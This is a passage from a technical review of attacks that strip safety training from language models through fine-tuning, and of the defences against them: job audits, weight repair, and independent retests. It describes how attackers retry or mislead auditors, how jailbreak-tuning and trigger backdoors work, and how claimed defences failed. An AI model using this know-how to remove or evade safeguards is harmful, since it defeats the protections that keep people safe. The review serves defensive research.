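Suppose a service handles 10,000 fine-tuning jobs a month and 10 of them are attacks. At the reported rates, the auditor catches five or six of the attacks and raises about 100 false alarms, so about 95% of its alarms concern honest customers. If 100 of the jobs were attacks, it would catch 56 and raise 99 false alarms. Automatic rejection would be hard to justify in either case, but a member of staff could review the flagged jobs, roughly 100 to 150 a month.

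An audit that used the training data and questions to both models cost about $1, while the fine-tuning jobs in the study cost an average of $120. Running ten audits and a final one would cost more than $10, but less than a tenth of the price of the job. The provider could run a single audit on every job and the full set on those with high scores, although nobody has measured the error rates of that combination.

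Attackers can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 56.2% chance of detection, at least one of five would go undetected 94% of the time. Providers can make this harder by closing an account after the first confirmed attack. But detection rates differed between attacks, and an attacker would choose a kind that the auditor tends to miss. An attacker could also write training data to mislead the auditor. The team's attempts to distract it failed, but they expect that a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

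## Repairing a model after fine-tuning

If an audit finds that fine-tuning has damaged a model, the provider can restore the refusals in the finished weights instead of rejecting the job. This lets the customer's training run as usual. Repeating the safety training is the most obvious method, but Huang and colleagues warned in their survey that it takes a lot of compute and may undo part of the customer's fine-tuning. Repair methods are therefore designed to make smaller changes to the weights with less compute. Some authors also class latent adversarial training (LAT) as repair. Repair is the main option for an organisation that downloads a model somebody else has fine-tuned, because it can't intervene at an earlier stage.

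### Why earlier defences fail under heavier training

Another argument for repairing a model after fine-tuning is that defences applied earlier depend on low learning rates. In *Antidote*, Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B at several learning rates on 5,000 examples, 20% of them harmful and the rest school mathematics. Each cell in the table gives the harmful score, followed by accuracy on the mathematics.

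| Method | Rate 0.000001 | Rate 0.00001 | Rate 0.0001 | Rate 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 70.3% / 14.0% | 80.1% / 23.1% | 77.8% / 21.9% | 79.8% / 23.3% |
| Vaccine | 66.0% / 10.9% | 79.4% / 25.5% | 80.6% / 24.2% | 77.5% / 25.8% |
| RepNoise | 70.1% / 12.6% | 79.0% / 24.9% | 80.2% / 23.5% | 75.5% / 24.7% |
| LDIFS | 56.1% / 4.8% | 59.0% / 5.4% | 68.5% / 6.1% | 78.5% / 14.1% |
| Lisa | 55.0% / 5.7% | 64.4% / 13.6% | 73.2% / 21.9% | 77.3% / 24.7% |
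| Antidote | 61.8% / 11.2% | 65.6% / 17.5% | 65.3% / 16.1% | 68.8% / 20.4% |

Vaccine and RepNoise, which act before fine-tuning, made little difference at any of these rates. LDIFS and Lisa, which act during it, kept the harmful score down at low rates, but at those rates the model learned little mathematics. At the highest rate, their harmful scores were within three points of the score with no defence. Their scores also rose with more passes over the data, from 55.4% after one pass to 75.0% after 40 for Lisa, and from 56.7% to 72.4% for LDIFS.

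A provider can't simply insist on a low learning rate, because the customer's task needs a higher one, so a defence should ideally work whatever the settings were. Antidote's harmful scores stayed between 61.5% and 66.8% regardless of the number of passes, but a model that gives harmful answers to more than 60% of harmful questions has not been repaired. Part of the problem was that the original safety training had never worked well, since the model's harmful score was already about 53% at a learning rate too low to teach it anything.

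### Setting harmful weights to zero

Antidote assumes that some weights are responsible for harmful answers and that removing them will restore safety, however they came to be harmful. To find them, the provider runs the fine-tuned model on harmful questions and answers and gives each weight a score borrowed from work on shrinking models:

score = |w| × ‖X‖, averaged over the harmful examples

where w is the weight and X is the input it multiplies. A weight of 0.5 with inputs of size 4 scores 2, and a weight of 1 with inputs of size 1 scores 1, so the smaller weight goes first. The provider sets the highest-scoring weights to zero in one pass. This took 0.04 hours in a pipeline of about 1.7 hours and did not raise peak memory.

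There is only weak evidence that the weights Antidote removes are specifically harmful. When Huang and colleagues scored the weights on harmless data instead of harmful data, the average harmful score was 68.5% rather than 67.4%. Antidote may therefore work mostly by removing weights that matter for everything the model does. With film reviews as the task, increasing the share of weights removed from 5% to 25% lowered the harmful score from 68.7% to 57.0% and accuracy from 94.5% to 80.1%.

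### Adding back a safety vector

RESTA, which Bhardwaj, Do and Poria proposed in 2024, treats safety as a direction in the space of weights. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, describe the usual recipe. The provider deliberately trains an unsafe copy of its aligned model on harmful data and subtracts the copy's weights from the original's. The difference is the safety vector, and the provider adds it to each customer's model:

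θ_deployed = θ_aligned + Δ_user + λ(θ_aligned − θ_unsafe)

Here Δ_user is the change that the customer's training made, and λ sets the strength of the repair. The repair requires no training after the customer's job, and the same vector can be used for every customer who started from the same model.

The strength, λ, is hard to choose because some models lose more safety in fine-tuning than others. Suppose that each unit of λ restores one unit of safety and removes half a unit of skill at the task. A customer's model that lost one unit of safety needs λ = 1, while one that lost four needs λ = 4. If the provider uses λ = 4 for everyone, the first model loses two units of skill instead of half a unit. Li and colleagues measured this problem on two models. Raising λ increased the share of safe answers from 10.5% to 74.4% in a model fine-tuned on harmful data, but reduced the summary score from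 50.4% to 6.3% in one fine-tuned on harmless dialogue summaries.

Other methods try to be more selective about what they change. SOMF (subspace-oriented model fusion) combines models within chosen subspaces of the weights. IRR looks for the parts of the customer's update that reduce safety and deletes only those. Han and Takahashi (2026) point out in *Safety Direction Adapter* that this kind of search can be accurate but is laborious, because the provider must repeat it for every model.

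### Projecting the update

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, keep the part of an update that lies in directions associated with safety training and discard the rest. For each layer, they subtract the base model's weights from the aligned model's, which gives a matrix V. The projection is

Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

and the layer's update ΔW becomes ĈΔW, but only if the two are sufficiently different. The test is their cosine similarity:

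⟨ΔW, ĈΔW⟩ / (‖ΔW‖ ‖ĈΔW‖) < τ

where τ is a threshold. Layers that pass above it keep their updates, because projecting every layer would remove too much of the customer's task.

In two dimensions, let V = (3, 4) and ΔW = (5, −5). Then VᵀV = 25 and VᵀΔW = 15 − 20 = −5, so

ĈΔW = (−5/25) × (3, 4) = (−0.6, −0.8)

The similarity is 1/(7.07 × 1) = 0.14. This is below τ = 0.35, the threshold used in one of the experiments, so the provider replaces the update with its projection, (−0.6, −0.8). For an update of (5, 0), the projection is (1.8, 2.4) and the similarity is 0.6, which is above the threshold, so the provider keeps the update.

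The projection can also keep the part of an update that weakens safety training. In the example, V points from the base model to the aligned one, but what remains of the first update, (−0.6, −0.8), points back towards the base model. The projection therefore protects a model mainly by shrinking the update, in this case from a length of 7.07 to 1. An update of exactly −V would undo the safety training completely, but its similarity is 1, so the method would leave it unchanged. Harmful fine-tuning probably doesn't reverse the safety training so exactly. Yang and colleagues found for AsFT that harmful updates were almost at right angles to it.

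In practice, Hsu and colleagues mostly use VVᵀ/‖V‖, which is about 250 times faster to compute than the exact projection and gave better results. It is not a true projection, because it changes the length of the result. In the example, it gives (−3, −4), which points in the same direction as the exact projection but is five times as long.

After Llama-2-7B-Chat had trained on 100 harmful examples, Safe LoRA lowered its harmfulness grade, on a scale from 1 to 5, from 4.66 to 1.06, the same as the original model's. Discarding the update would have worked just as well, because the data contained no legitimate task and Safe LoRA projected every layer. A mixture of 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples is a fairer test. Projecting 7 of the LoRA layers, about 11%, cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 45.5% to 8.8%, while the summary score fell only from 50.7% to 49.8%.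 Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed projection in about 35% of its layers for a similar balance.

Later tests of Safe LoRA gave conflicting results. *Panacea* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested it on three aligned models and measured an average harmful score of 44.5%, compared with 43.5% for no defence. Accuracy also hardly changed, which suggests that Safe LoRA altered the models very little at those settings. Li and colleagues tested it on Llama-3.1-8B after training on a mixture of summaries and harmful data. It raised the share of safe answers from 11% to 83%, but lowered the summary score from 47% to 8%.

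A more basic objection is that safety may not occupy a separate part of the weights to project onto. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models on mathematics, on harmful answers, or on a mixture of the two. They kept only the part of each update that lay in the main directions of the safety training. This preserved more mathematical ability in the models trained on mathematics, and more harmfulness in those trained on harmful answers, than keeping random directions did. Removing the main safety directions from the mixed update reduced harmfulness and mathematical ability together.

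These results weaken the explanation of why Safe LoRA works more than they weaken the case for using it. A provider can still find a setting that greatly reduces harmfulness with little loss of accuracy, as Hsu and colleagues did with the summaries, but it has no reason to expect the same setting to suit the next customer.

### A perturbation computed during training

Wang and colleagues started with a cruder method, adding random Gaussian noise to a model's weights after harmful fine-tuning. The more noise they added, the lower the model's harmful score and the worse it did at the customer's task. At the highest noise level, its accuracy on school mathematics was 0.7%, so some of the apparent safety probably came from general damage to the model.

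Random noise is an inefficient way to raise harmful loss. In a model with a million weights, a random change typically has only about a thousandth of its length in any one chosen direction, so it has to be large to have much effect. Panacea chooses the direction instead. During fine-tuning it solves

max over w, max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ, of λ[h(w + ε) − h(w)] − g(w)

where w is the weights, g is the loss on the customer's data, h is the harmful loss and ε is a perturbation no longer than ρ. The best ε for given weights points straight up the harmful gradient:

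ε = ρ ∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖

The provider updates ε at every training step and adds the final ε to the finished weights. The provider therefore has to control the customer's training, and each step requires computing two extra gradients on harmful data.

Wang and colleagues report that Panacea reduces harmful scores by "up to" 21.2%, but this figure is an average reduction in percentage points, not a maximum. Across datasets with 0% to 20% harmful data, the average score fell from 40.3% to 19.1%, a relative reduction of 53%. With 20% harmful data, the score fell by 32.2 points, from 67.0% to 34.8%, which still left about a third of the answers harmful. Average accuracy on the mathematics task was 16.2%, slightly above the 15.8% without a defence. Panacea was less effective on other tasks. For news classification with 10% harmful data, the harmful score fell only from 54.3% to 44.5%.

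Nearly all of Panacea's benefit came from the final addition. When the model was trained on mathematics with 10% harmful data, its harmful score was 20.1% with the addition and 44.3% without it, close to the 45.8% for ordinary training. A provider could possibly train the model normally and take one step up the harmful gradient at the end, which would save most of the extra computation. Strengthening the defence with a tenfold increase in λ lowered the harmful score to 5.3%, but with the usual loss of accuracy, from 16.7% to 8.7%.

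With security vectors, an earlier method, the provider first trains a removable component on harmful data and leaves it switched on while the model trains on the customer's data. The component keeps the loss on harmful examples low, so the main weights have little to learn from them. The provider removes the component after fine-tuning. Unlike Panacea, this method doesn't explicitly look for the change that raises harmful loss the most.

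### Whether repair depends on the cause of the damage

Huang and colleagues argued that Antidote should work regardless of how the harmful weights it removes arose. Their results support this for the number of training passes but only partly for the learning rate, since Antidote's harmful score rose from 61.8% to 68.8% between the lowest and highest rates in the table. The score also rose with the share of harmful data in Wang and colleagues' retest, from 2.3% with no harmful data to 27.2% with 10% and 35.3% with 20%.

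The best evidence for safety vectors comes from Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, a software library for testing defences under shared conditions. They fine-tuned Llama models on harmless data, which damaged them to very different degrees, and then added a vector taken from a model with extra safety training. The table shows the average refusal rate on seven sets of harmful requests.

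| Model and fine-tuning data | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, law | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% |

The vector raised the refusal rate of all four models, and the worst-damaged model gained the most. But only the mildly damaged model recovered its original refusal rate, which it exceeded by a wide margin, so the same repair was too weak for three models and perhaps too strong for the fourth. These are single runs, and a higher refusal rate can also mean that a model has started to refuse harmless requests.

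The repairs differ more after deliberate attacks. Li and colleagues fine-tuned every weight of Llama-3.1-8B on one of three harmful datasets and applied each repair at a fixed strength. The table shows the share of answers to harmful requests that a safety classifier judged safe.

| Repair | 100 examples (Shadow Alignment) | 500 examples (PureBad) | 1,000 examples (SafeRLHF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 10% | 11% |
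| RESTA | 99% | 15% | 8% |
| Safe LoRA | 18% | 8% | 23% |
| SafeDelta, another projection method | 18% | 12% | 15% |
| One safety example | 100% | 67% | 13% |
| TRACE | 100% | 100% | 100% |

RESTA repaired the first model almost completely but did nothing useful for the third. The datasets differ in both content and size, so the table can't show which caused the difference. More training doesn't always make repair harder. On Qwen3.5-9B with the smallest dataset, training for 30 passes instead of 5 raised the share of safe answers after SafeDelta from 44% to 83%. Li and colleagues suspect that SafeDelta acts only on large updates, so it corrects more when an attack moves the weights further.

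Most of these repair methods therefore do depend on what caused the damage. A provider can apply them without knowing the training settings, but it needs to know how bad the damage is to choose how strong a repair to use.

### Repair with very little safety data

The survey's first objection to repeating safety training was the resources it requires, but two papers from 2026 suggest that the full alignment set may be unnecessary. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) trained damaged models for ten passes on a single example, a question about bypassing security checks paired with a short refusal. This took a minute or two. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, 95.5% of harmful requests succeeded on Llama-3.1-8B, and none did after the repair. The success rate fell from 98.5% to 16.4% on Mistral-7B and from 98.8% to 10.0% on Qwen2.5-7B, leaving both slightly safer than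 before the attack. When the team mixed the harmful examples into ordinary datasets, the repair changed accuracy on the customer's task by at most 0.2 points.

The proposed explanation is that different refusals push the weights in much the same direction. The main directions of the gradient from one example had an overlap of 0.75 to 0.94 with those from 256 examples, where 1 would mean identical. The choice of example still matters. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, a general refusal reduced the success rate from 95.2% to zero, while a refusal about malware reduced it only to 16.4%.

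*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) also suggests that models keep their safety knowledge when fine-tuning accidentally weakens their refusals. After fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough to restore refusals. A fixed prefix, with no change to the weights, cut the success rate of harmful requests from 59.6% to 2.1% in one set-up and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another. Since the prefix contains no safety knowledge, the model must have retained its own.

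Zhang and colleagues say that one example is enough to repair a model however much harmful data it was trained on, having tested up to 1,000 harmful examples. But when Li and colleagues retested the repair on a model trained on 1,000 harmful examples from another dataset, only 13% of its answers were safe. They also found that the repair cut accuracy at writing database queries from 81% to 19% when the customer's data contained nothing harmful, but not when harmful data was mixed in. Li and colleagues were promoting a competing method and used different test questions and judges, so neither result is conclusive. A provider could try one example first, since that takes very little compute, and then test the repaired model.

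### Training the patch in advance

TRACE has the strongest published results of any repair here. Like RESTA, it has the provider add a patch to every customer's model, but it learns the patch instead of computing it by subtraction. The provider simulates a fine-tuning run on its own mixture of harmful and harmless data. After each step, it freezes the damaged weights and trains a small LoRA patch that restores refusals and preserves ordinary answers when added to them. The patch is therefore trained on a series of models ranging from nearly intact to badly damaged. PATCHER also trains against long simulated attacks, but it changes the model before release, while TRACE leaves that model unchanged and prepares a patch to add after fine-tuning.

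When the customer mixed harmful and ordinary data, TRACE kept at least 94% of answers safe, and accuracy stayed within 1.7 points of the unrepaired model. After 30 passes over the harmful data, at least 98.7% of answers were safe. Preparing the patch took about 21 minutes, and applying it took 0.4 seconds per customer, compared with 6.7 seconds for RESTA.

The patch had to be trained along the whole simulated run. A patch trained only on the original model left 16% of answers safe, and one trained only on the end of the run left 9%. Removing the ordinary task data from either phase made the patched model repeat the same tokens and lowered its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, to 24.7%, about the level of random guessing. This fits Ponkshe and colleagues' finding fairly well. A small patch can restore refusals, but it can also damage the model's other abilities unless the training prevents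 this.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Li and colleagues trained the patch on a single fixed refusal, which might make the model refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, and they did not test for this. They varied the number of passes but not the learning rate, which was half of Antidote's criticism of earlier defences. The results also depend on the judge. After training on PureBad, one classifier rated at most 10% of the answers safe, while a second judge, GPT-5.6-Luna, counted 58% as refusals. With the second judge, the patch raised that figure to 96%, which is still a large improvement but from a much higher starting point.

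### Repairing models that other people trained

Han and Takahashi studied public models, whereas the experiments described so far used models that the researchers had damaged themselves. Eight models derived from Llama-3.2-1B scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety than Meta's instruction-tuned version, ranging from 17.5 points lower to 6.2 points higher. Their patch, SDA, takes a direction associated with safety from the instruction-tuned model and adds it to each derived model's weights as a small adapter, with no training. It raised safety by about 8.5 points on average, to above the instruction-tuned model's level, with little change in general ability or in refusals of harmless requests. Average safety had not fallen in models derived from Qwen3-1.7B, and the patch involved a sharper trade-off there. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without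 Retraining* (2026) uses a similar method, SPECTRA, which writes the base model's refusal direction into the fine-tuned weights.

An organisation can remove the SDA adapter as easily as it attached it. This is convenient for honest users, but a dishonest user can remove the adapter just as easily. Han and Takahashi do not claim robustness against attackers who have the weights, and they warn that publishing such directions risks misuse.

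*HyperSafe* (2026) generates a small safety classifier for each fine-tuned model from that model's internal activity. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and refuses prompts that the classifier flags. This reduced the rate of harmful answers from 19–31% to below 1% and kept average task accuracy within 1% of the fine-tuned model's. The underlying model remains unsafe, so the method suits a provider that controls every request.

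Restoring general refusals may also leave the harm from fine-tuning in place. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusal rate on ordinary harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. Repair raised it to 93.5%, so a provider that ran only standard refusal tests would have recorded a complete success. But on prompts designed to provoke unlawful discrimination, the share of answers that cited attributes such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8% after fine-tuning, and the repair lowered it only to 91.7%. Adding steering of the model's internal activity to the repair lowered it to 83.3%.

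## How the defences perform in common tests

Most results so far come from the team that proposed a defence or from a team promoting a rival. Since late 2024, a few groups have tested mostly other teams' defences. The defences have usually done worse in these tests than in the papers that introduced them.

### Why the published results cannot be ranked

A fair comparison needs the same starting model, attack and judge, but published papers often share none of these. *TamperBench* looked at four well-known defences (Vaccine, TAR, Circuit-Breaking and LAT) and three common measures of harmfulness. The Vaccine paper had used one of the three measures, the LAT paper had used the other two, and the TAR and Circuit-Breaking papers had used none.

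Alignment-stage and fine-tuning-stage defences tend to be tested on different starting models. The selective table in Huang and colleagues' survey lists ten alignment-stage defences for language models. For seven of them, the developers started from a model without safety training and aligned it themselves. For 12 of the 17 fine-tuning-stage defences in the table, the developers started from a model that already had safety training. The developers' own alignment is probably weaker than a company's, so a harmful score of 20% after an attack could be a good result in one group of papers and a poor one in the other.

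Papers also differ in what they mean by preserving a model's abilities. Rosati and colleagues ran seven standard tests on their RepNoise model, including one on ethics and one on stereotypes, and no score moved by more than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Booster paper mainly measured performance on the customer's task, such as sorting film reviews. A model could easily do well on one of these checks and badly on the other.

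Attack strength is the hardest condition to equalise. Tamirisa and colleagues settled on many of their test attacks on TAR early in the project and added others that had broken intermediate versions. A defence will tend to look stronger against attacks its developers have already repaired it against than against attacks designed by someone else.

### The retests of RepNoise and TAR

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested RepNoise and TAR in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, using the protected models that the defences' developers had released. The retests mostly used attacks that the developers said the defences could withstand.

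Researchers retesting RepNoise first reran the original attack with the original code, changing only the order of the training data, which they shuffled. The original code used a fixed order, so every run had given the same result. They ran the shuffled attack five times at each of three learning rates. At the two higher rates, the most successful run left the protected model about as harmful as the unprotected one. The attack worked more consistently when they replaced the developers' training code with a widely used library.

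The TAR retest gave similar results. In the original paper, two of three attacks failed completely and the third brought accuracy on the biosecurity questions back to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, and the best run of each passed 60%, close to the model's score before TAR. Some runs failed, apparently because the first few updates were so large that they wrecked the model. An attack adjusted to stay stable in those steps succeeded much more reliably. TAR may therefore have worked partly by making training unstable, as SpecDef does on purpose.

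RepNoise and TAR were supposed to remove harmful information from models, but some of it came back after training on data meant to be harmless. Training on 100 harmless examples largely restored the RepNoise model's harmful answers. The TAR model recovered most of its biosecurity score after training on the ordinary text that its developers had wanted it to remember. This result may be weaker evidence than it seems, because Tamirisa and colleagues later found forbidden material in that text.

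Results also depended on how the questions were asked and graded. The first released version of TAR scored about 25% on the biosecurity questions in the standard format, no better than guessing, but over 45% when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and had people or GPT-4o read the full answers. A second version no longer had this weakness, but it was overly cautious about harmless biology questions.

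Qi and colleagues also objected to averaging results across attacks. The version of the TAR paper they examined reported 28 attacks, 20 of them variations on fine-tuning with one dataset. Only two used LoRA, and both largely broke the defence. If 26 attacks left a model at 25% and two restored it to 65%, the average would be under 28%. That would look like near-complete protection, even though an attacker needs only one attack that works.

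Qi and colleagues contacted the developers of both defences to check that their own implementations were correct, and used the second version of TAR for most of the retests because its developers asked them to. They report that TAR was earlier claimed to resist up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. In the abstract of the published TAR paper, Tamirisa and colleagues claim resistance to "hundreds of steps", which is much closer to what the retests support. Qi and colleagues accept that both defences may still make some attacks require more resources.

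### Claimed and measured resistance

In their review of the literature, Casper and colleagues found that developers often report that a model withstands fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but that the best defences lasted only several hundred steps when other people attacked the models. Methods that survived longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

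Part of this gap comes from the units. One training step usually processes many examples. At 32 examples per step, one pass through 10,000 examples takes about 313 steps, so a developer who reports 10,000 examples and a tester who reports 300 steps could be describing attacks of about the same length. *TamperBench*, citing the review, gives both figures in steps, which makes the difference look larger. But TAR's earlier claim was in steps, so that gap was real.

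Neither unit is a good measure of an attack's cost. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They add that researchers haven't agreed on whether to measure attacks in tokens, steps, computation or effort. The review's figure of several hundred steps applies to defences added after pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted attacks for longer, but the models' own developers ran those tests.

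### How TamperBench works

*TamperBench* is the broadest of these tests. It covers 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences, tested using weights that the defences' developers published. Stephen Casper, a member of the *TamperBench* team, also helped develop one of these defences, LAT.

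The team ran nine attacks on each model. Two fine-tuned it on harmless data, to represent accidents. Six fine-tuned it on harmful data, including one in several languages and three kinds of "jailbreak-tuning", which combines harmful examples with prompts like those people use to get round refusals. The ninth disturbed the model's internal activity without changing its weights.

Software ran 40 trials for each combination of model and attack to search for the most damaging settings. The 21 models and nine attacks made 189 combinations, or about 7,560 trials. The team reported the most harmful result among the trials in which the model lost no more than 10% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. A model that started at 45%, for example, could lose up to 4.5 percentage points.

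This limit is needed because a broken model can look dangerous. Without it, the search on Qwen3-8B with full fine-tuning produced a model whose MMLU-Pro score had fallen from 59% to 18%. Such a model may agree to every request but be of little use to anyone planning harm. The limit also allows a fair test of defences that make a model collapse under harmful training. If such a defence works, the search should find no settings that make the model both harmful and capable.

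The harmfulness measure, StrongREJECT, scores each answer from 0 to 1 for how far it complies and how specific and convincing it is, so an average of 0.85 doesn't mean that 85% of the answers were harmful. Its scores correlated only moderately with those of three other harmfulness tests (0.54 to 0.71). The ability measure, MMLU-Pro, seems more dependable. When a model lost at least 10% on MMLU-Pro, it also lost at least 10% on each of four other tests in 79% to 89% of cases. But the team used only 560 MMLU-Pro questions, few enough that chance alone can move a score by about two points, so some of the selected models may have lost slightly more ability than the limit allows.

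### Results for the 21 models

For every model, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 without reducing the model's abilities beyond the limit. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. One kind of jailbreak-tuning was the most damaging attack on 14 of the 21 models, with an average of 0.84. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning was nearly as effective, at 0.82 when it updated all the weights and 0.81 with LoRA.

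Ordinary safety training made no consistent difference to how easily a model could be made harmful. After an attack, Qwen3 models post-trained by their developer were slightly less harmful than their base versions. The post-trained 4-billion-parameter model had an average harmfulness score of 0.76 across malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for its base version. Post-trained Llama 3 models scored higher than their base versions because they refused about as often after an attack but gave better answers to harmful questions.

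Larger models were not more resistant either. In a smaller experiment with LoRA and 64 harmful examples, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. These tests covered only two large models and one or two attacks each, so they don't show that larger models are generally easier to attack.

Two of the five defended models did somewhat better than plain Llama-3-8B-Instruct. CRL, an extension of Circuit-Breaking, lowered average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but made no difference against malicious attacks. TAR lowered the worst result by 0.12, but it also reduced the model's MMLU-Pro score before any attack from about 0.45 to about 0.18. About 0.08 of that loss came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. StrongREJECT scores are higher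 for specific and convincing answers, so TAR may seem safer partly because the model has become worse at answering anything.

### Seven defences on three models

Only a few defences have published weights, so *TamperBench* also reimplemented seven: Booster, TAR, CRL, CTRL, SDD, T-Vaccine and RSN-Tune. The first six include examples of attack simulation, curated data and deliberate loss of ability, and RSN-Tune is another alignment-stage method. *TamperBench* applied each defence to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B with the settings from the original papers, then attacked the resulting 21 models in the same way as before.

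TAR had the clearest effect, though it was small. It reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average harmfulness under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 but had no effect on the other two models. With Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD, average harmfulness for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B was within 0.04 of the undefended models' averages.

SDD is the only one of the seven defences designed to make a model lose its abilities under harmful training, but the search found settings that made SDD models nearly as harmful as undefended ones without exceeding the limit on lost ability. The SDD paper reports a large loss of general knowledge after an attack, but its tests didn't include a search for settings that would avoid that loss.

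On the Llama models, CTRL and T-Vaccine cut MMLU-Pro scores from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09 before any attack, and average harmfulness after malicious attacks was still 0.70 or more. Such a severe loss suggests that the original settings did not suit these newer models. The results are therefore a fair warning against using published settings unchanged, but weaker evidence of how well either method could work with careful tuning.

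### Weak and strong attacks

*TamperBench* addressed the question of tuning for two defences, Booster and a second implementation of TAR. It also introduced a weaker attack, because several of the defences were designed for milder conditions. This attack used LoRA for at most 64 steps on data that was only 2% harmful.

To tune the defence, the team first searched for the version of the weak attack that did the most damage to the undefended model, then for the defence settings that best withstood it. Finally, they searched again for both the weak and the strong attack against the tuned defence, so the attacker could respond to the defender's choices. The table shows the improvements under the weak attack that the team highlights from six combinations of defence and model.

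| Defence and model | Harmfulness after the weak attack | Harmfulness after the strong attack, with tuned defence |
|---|---|---|
| Booster, Qwen3-8B | 0.56 → 0.07 | at least 0.82 |
| Booster, Llama-3-8B | 0.56 → 0.41 | at least 0.82 |
| TAR, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.39 → 0.22 | at least 0.82 |

The weak attack resembles a case where a customer of a fine-tuning service uploads a mostly ordinary dataset with a few harmful examples, perhaps by accident. At eight examples per step, 64 steps would cover 512 examples, about ten of them harmful. This is an easier test than those in Booster's own paper, where 10% or 20% of the data was harmful. Many real jobs would also run for longer. But a provider that fixes the training settings would not give the customer 40 attempts to find the most damaging settings.

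The strong attack represents someone who has downloaded the weights, can choose the training data and settings, and can try repeatedly. No defence in the comparison gave much protection against it. Qi and colleagues compare limited claims of protection to the ratings for household safes, one of which certifies only that a safe withstands an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. Booster might justify a modest claim of this kind on Qwen3-8B, but it performed much worse on Llama-3-8B, so a developer would have to repeat the test for each model.

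Tuning also reduced the loss of general ability in five of the six combinations, compared with standard settings. For Booster on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the loss in MMLU-Pro score fell from 0.14 to 0.08. That is still a large loss for a model that starts at about 0.45, and few developers would accept it for protection against only weak attacks.

### Attacks and defences from different stages

*TamperBench* covers only defences that a developer builds in before release. For methods that act during or after fine-tuning, the nearest thing to a common test is the set of experiments in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a May 2026 survey by Li, Liu and colleagues. The experiments used three base models from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, and the instruction-tuned versions of the two larger ones.

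Lisa was tested by fine-tuning models on 2,000 film reviews and similar items, 200 of them harmful. It lowered the harmful score from 89.0% to 78.5% on the 3-billion-parameter Llama instruction model, and from 90.0% to 77.5% on the Qwen one. The experiment can't show whether Lisa interferes with learning the customer's task, because the models barely learned it with or without Lisa. Their accuracy stayed between 53% and 55% on a task with two possible labels, where guessing would score about 50%. The paper nevertheless concludes from this stable accuracy that Lisa doesn't harm the task.

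The test of SaLoRA has a similar weakness. The Llama model refused 82% of harmful requests before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, it refused 99% with SaLoRA and 95% with ordinary LoRA, so there was no damage for SaLoRA to prevent. When 5% of the data was harmful, 84% of harmful requests succeeded with SaLoRA and 96% without it. On the Qwen model, the figures were 88% and 94%.

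The survey's cross-stage experiments test an attack from one stage against a defence from another. Most of the attacks plant a backdoor, but most of the defences target a general loss of refusals. In two experiments, the team planted the same kind of backdoor during fine-tuning and then applied a repair method. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded when the trigger was present. Its first column of figures comes from a separate experiment with no repair.

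| Model | Separate experiment | Before → after Antidote | Before → after Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 84% | 94% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96% | 64% → 98% | 74% → 62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 82% | 84% → 44% | 80% → 70% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 70% → 70% | 62% → 36% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 56% | 4% → 6% | 8% → 0% |

Antidote helped one model and made another much worse. On the Llama-3.2-3B base model, it also raised the success rate without the trigger from 4% to 88%. Removing weights seems to have destroyed what little tendency the model had to refuse. Safe LoRA was gentler and lowered the success rate on four of the five models.

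Most of these changes are hard to interpret because the attack's success rate varied so much between experiments. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, it was 56% in one and 4% in another. A fall of 10 or 12 points after Safe LoRA could therefore be due to chance. The test set had only 50 requests, so each one is worth two points, and the team counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "sorry". Antidote's two large effects are more likely to be real.

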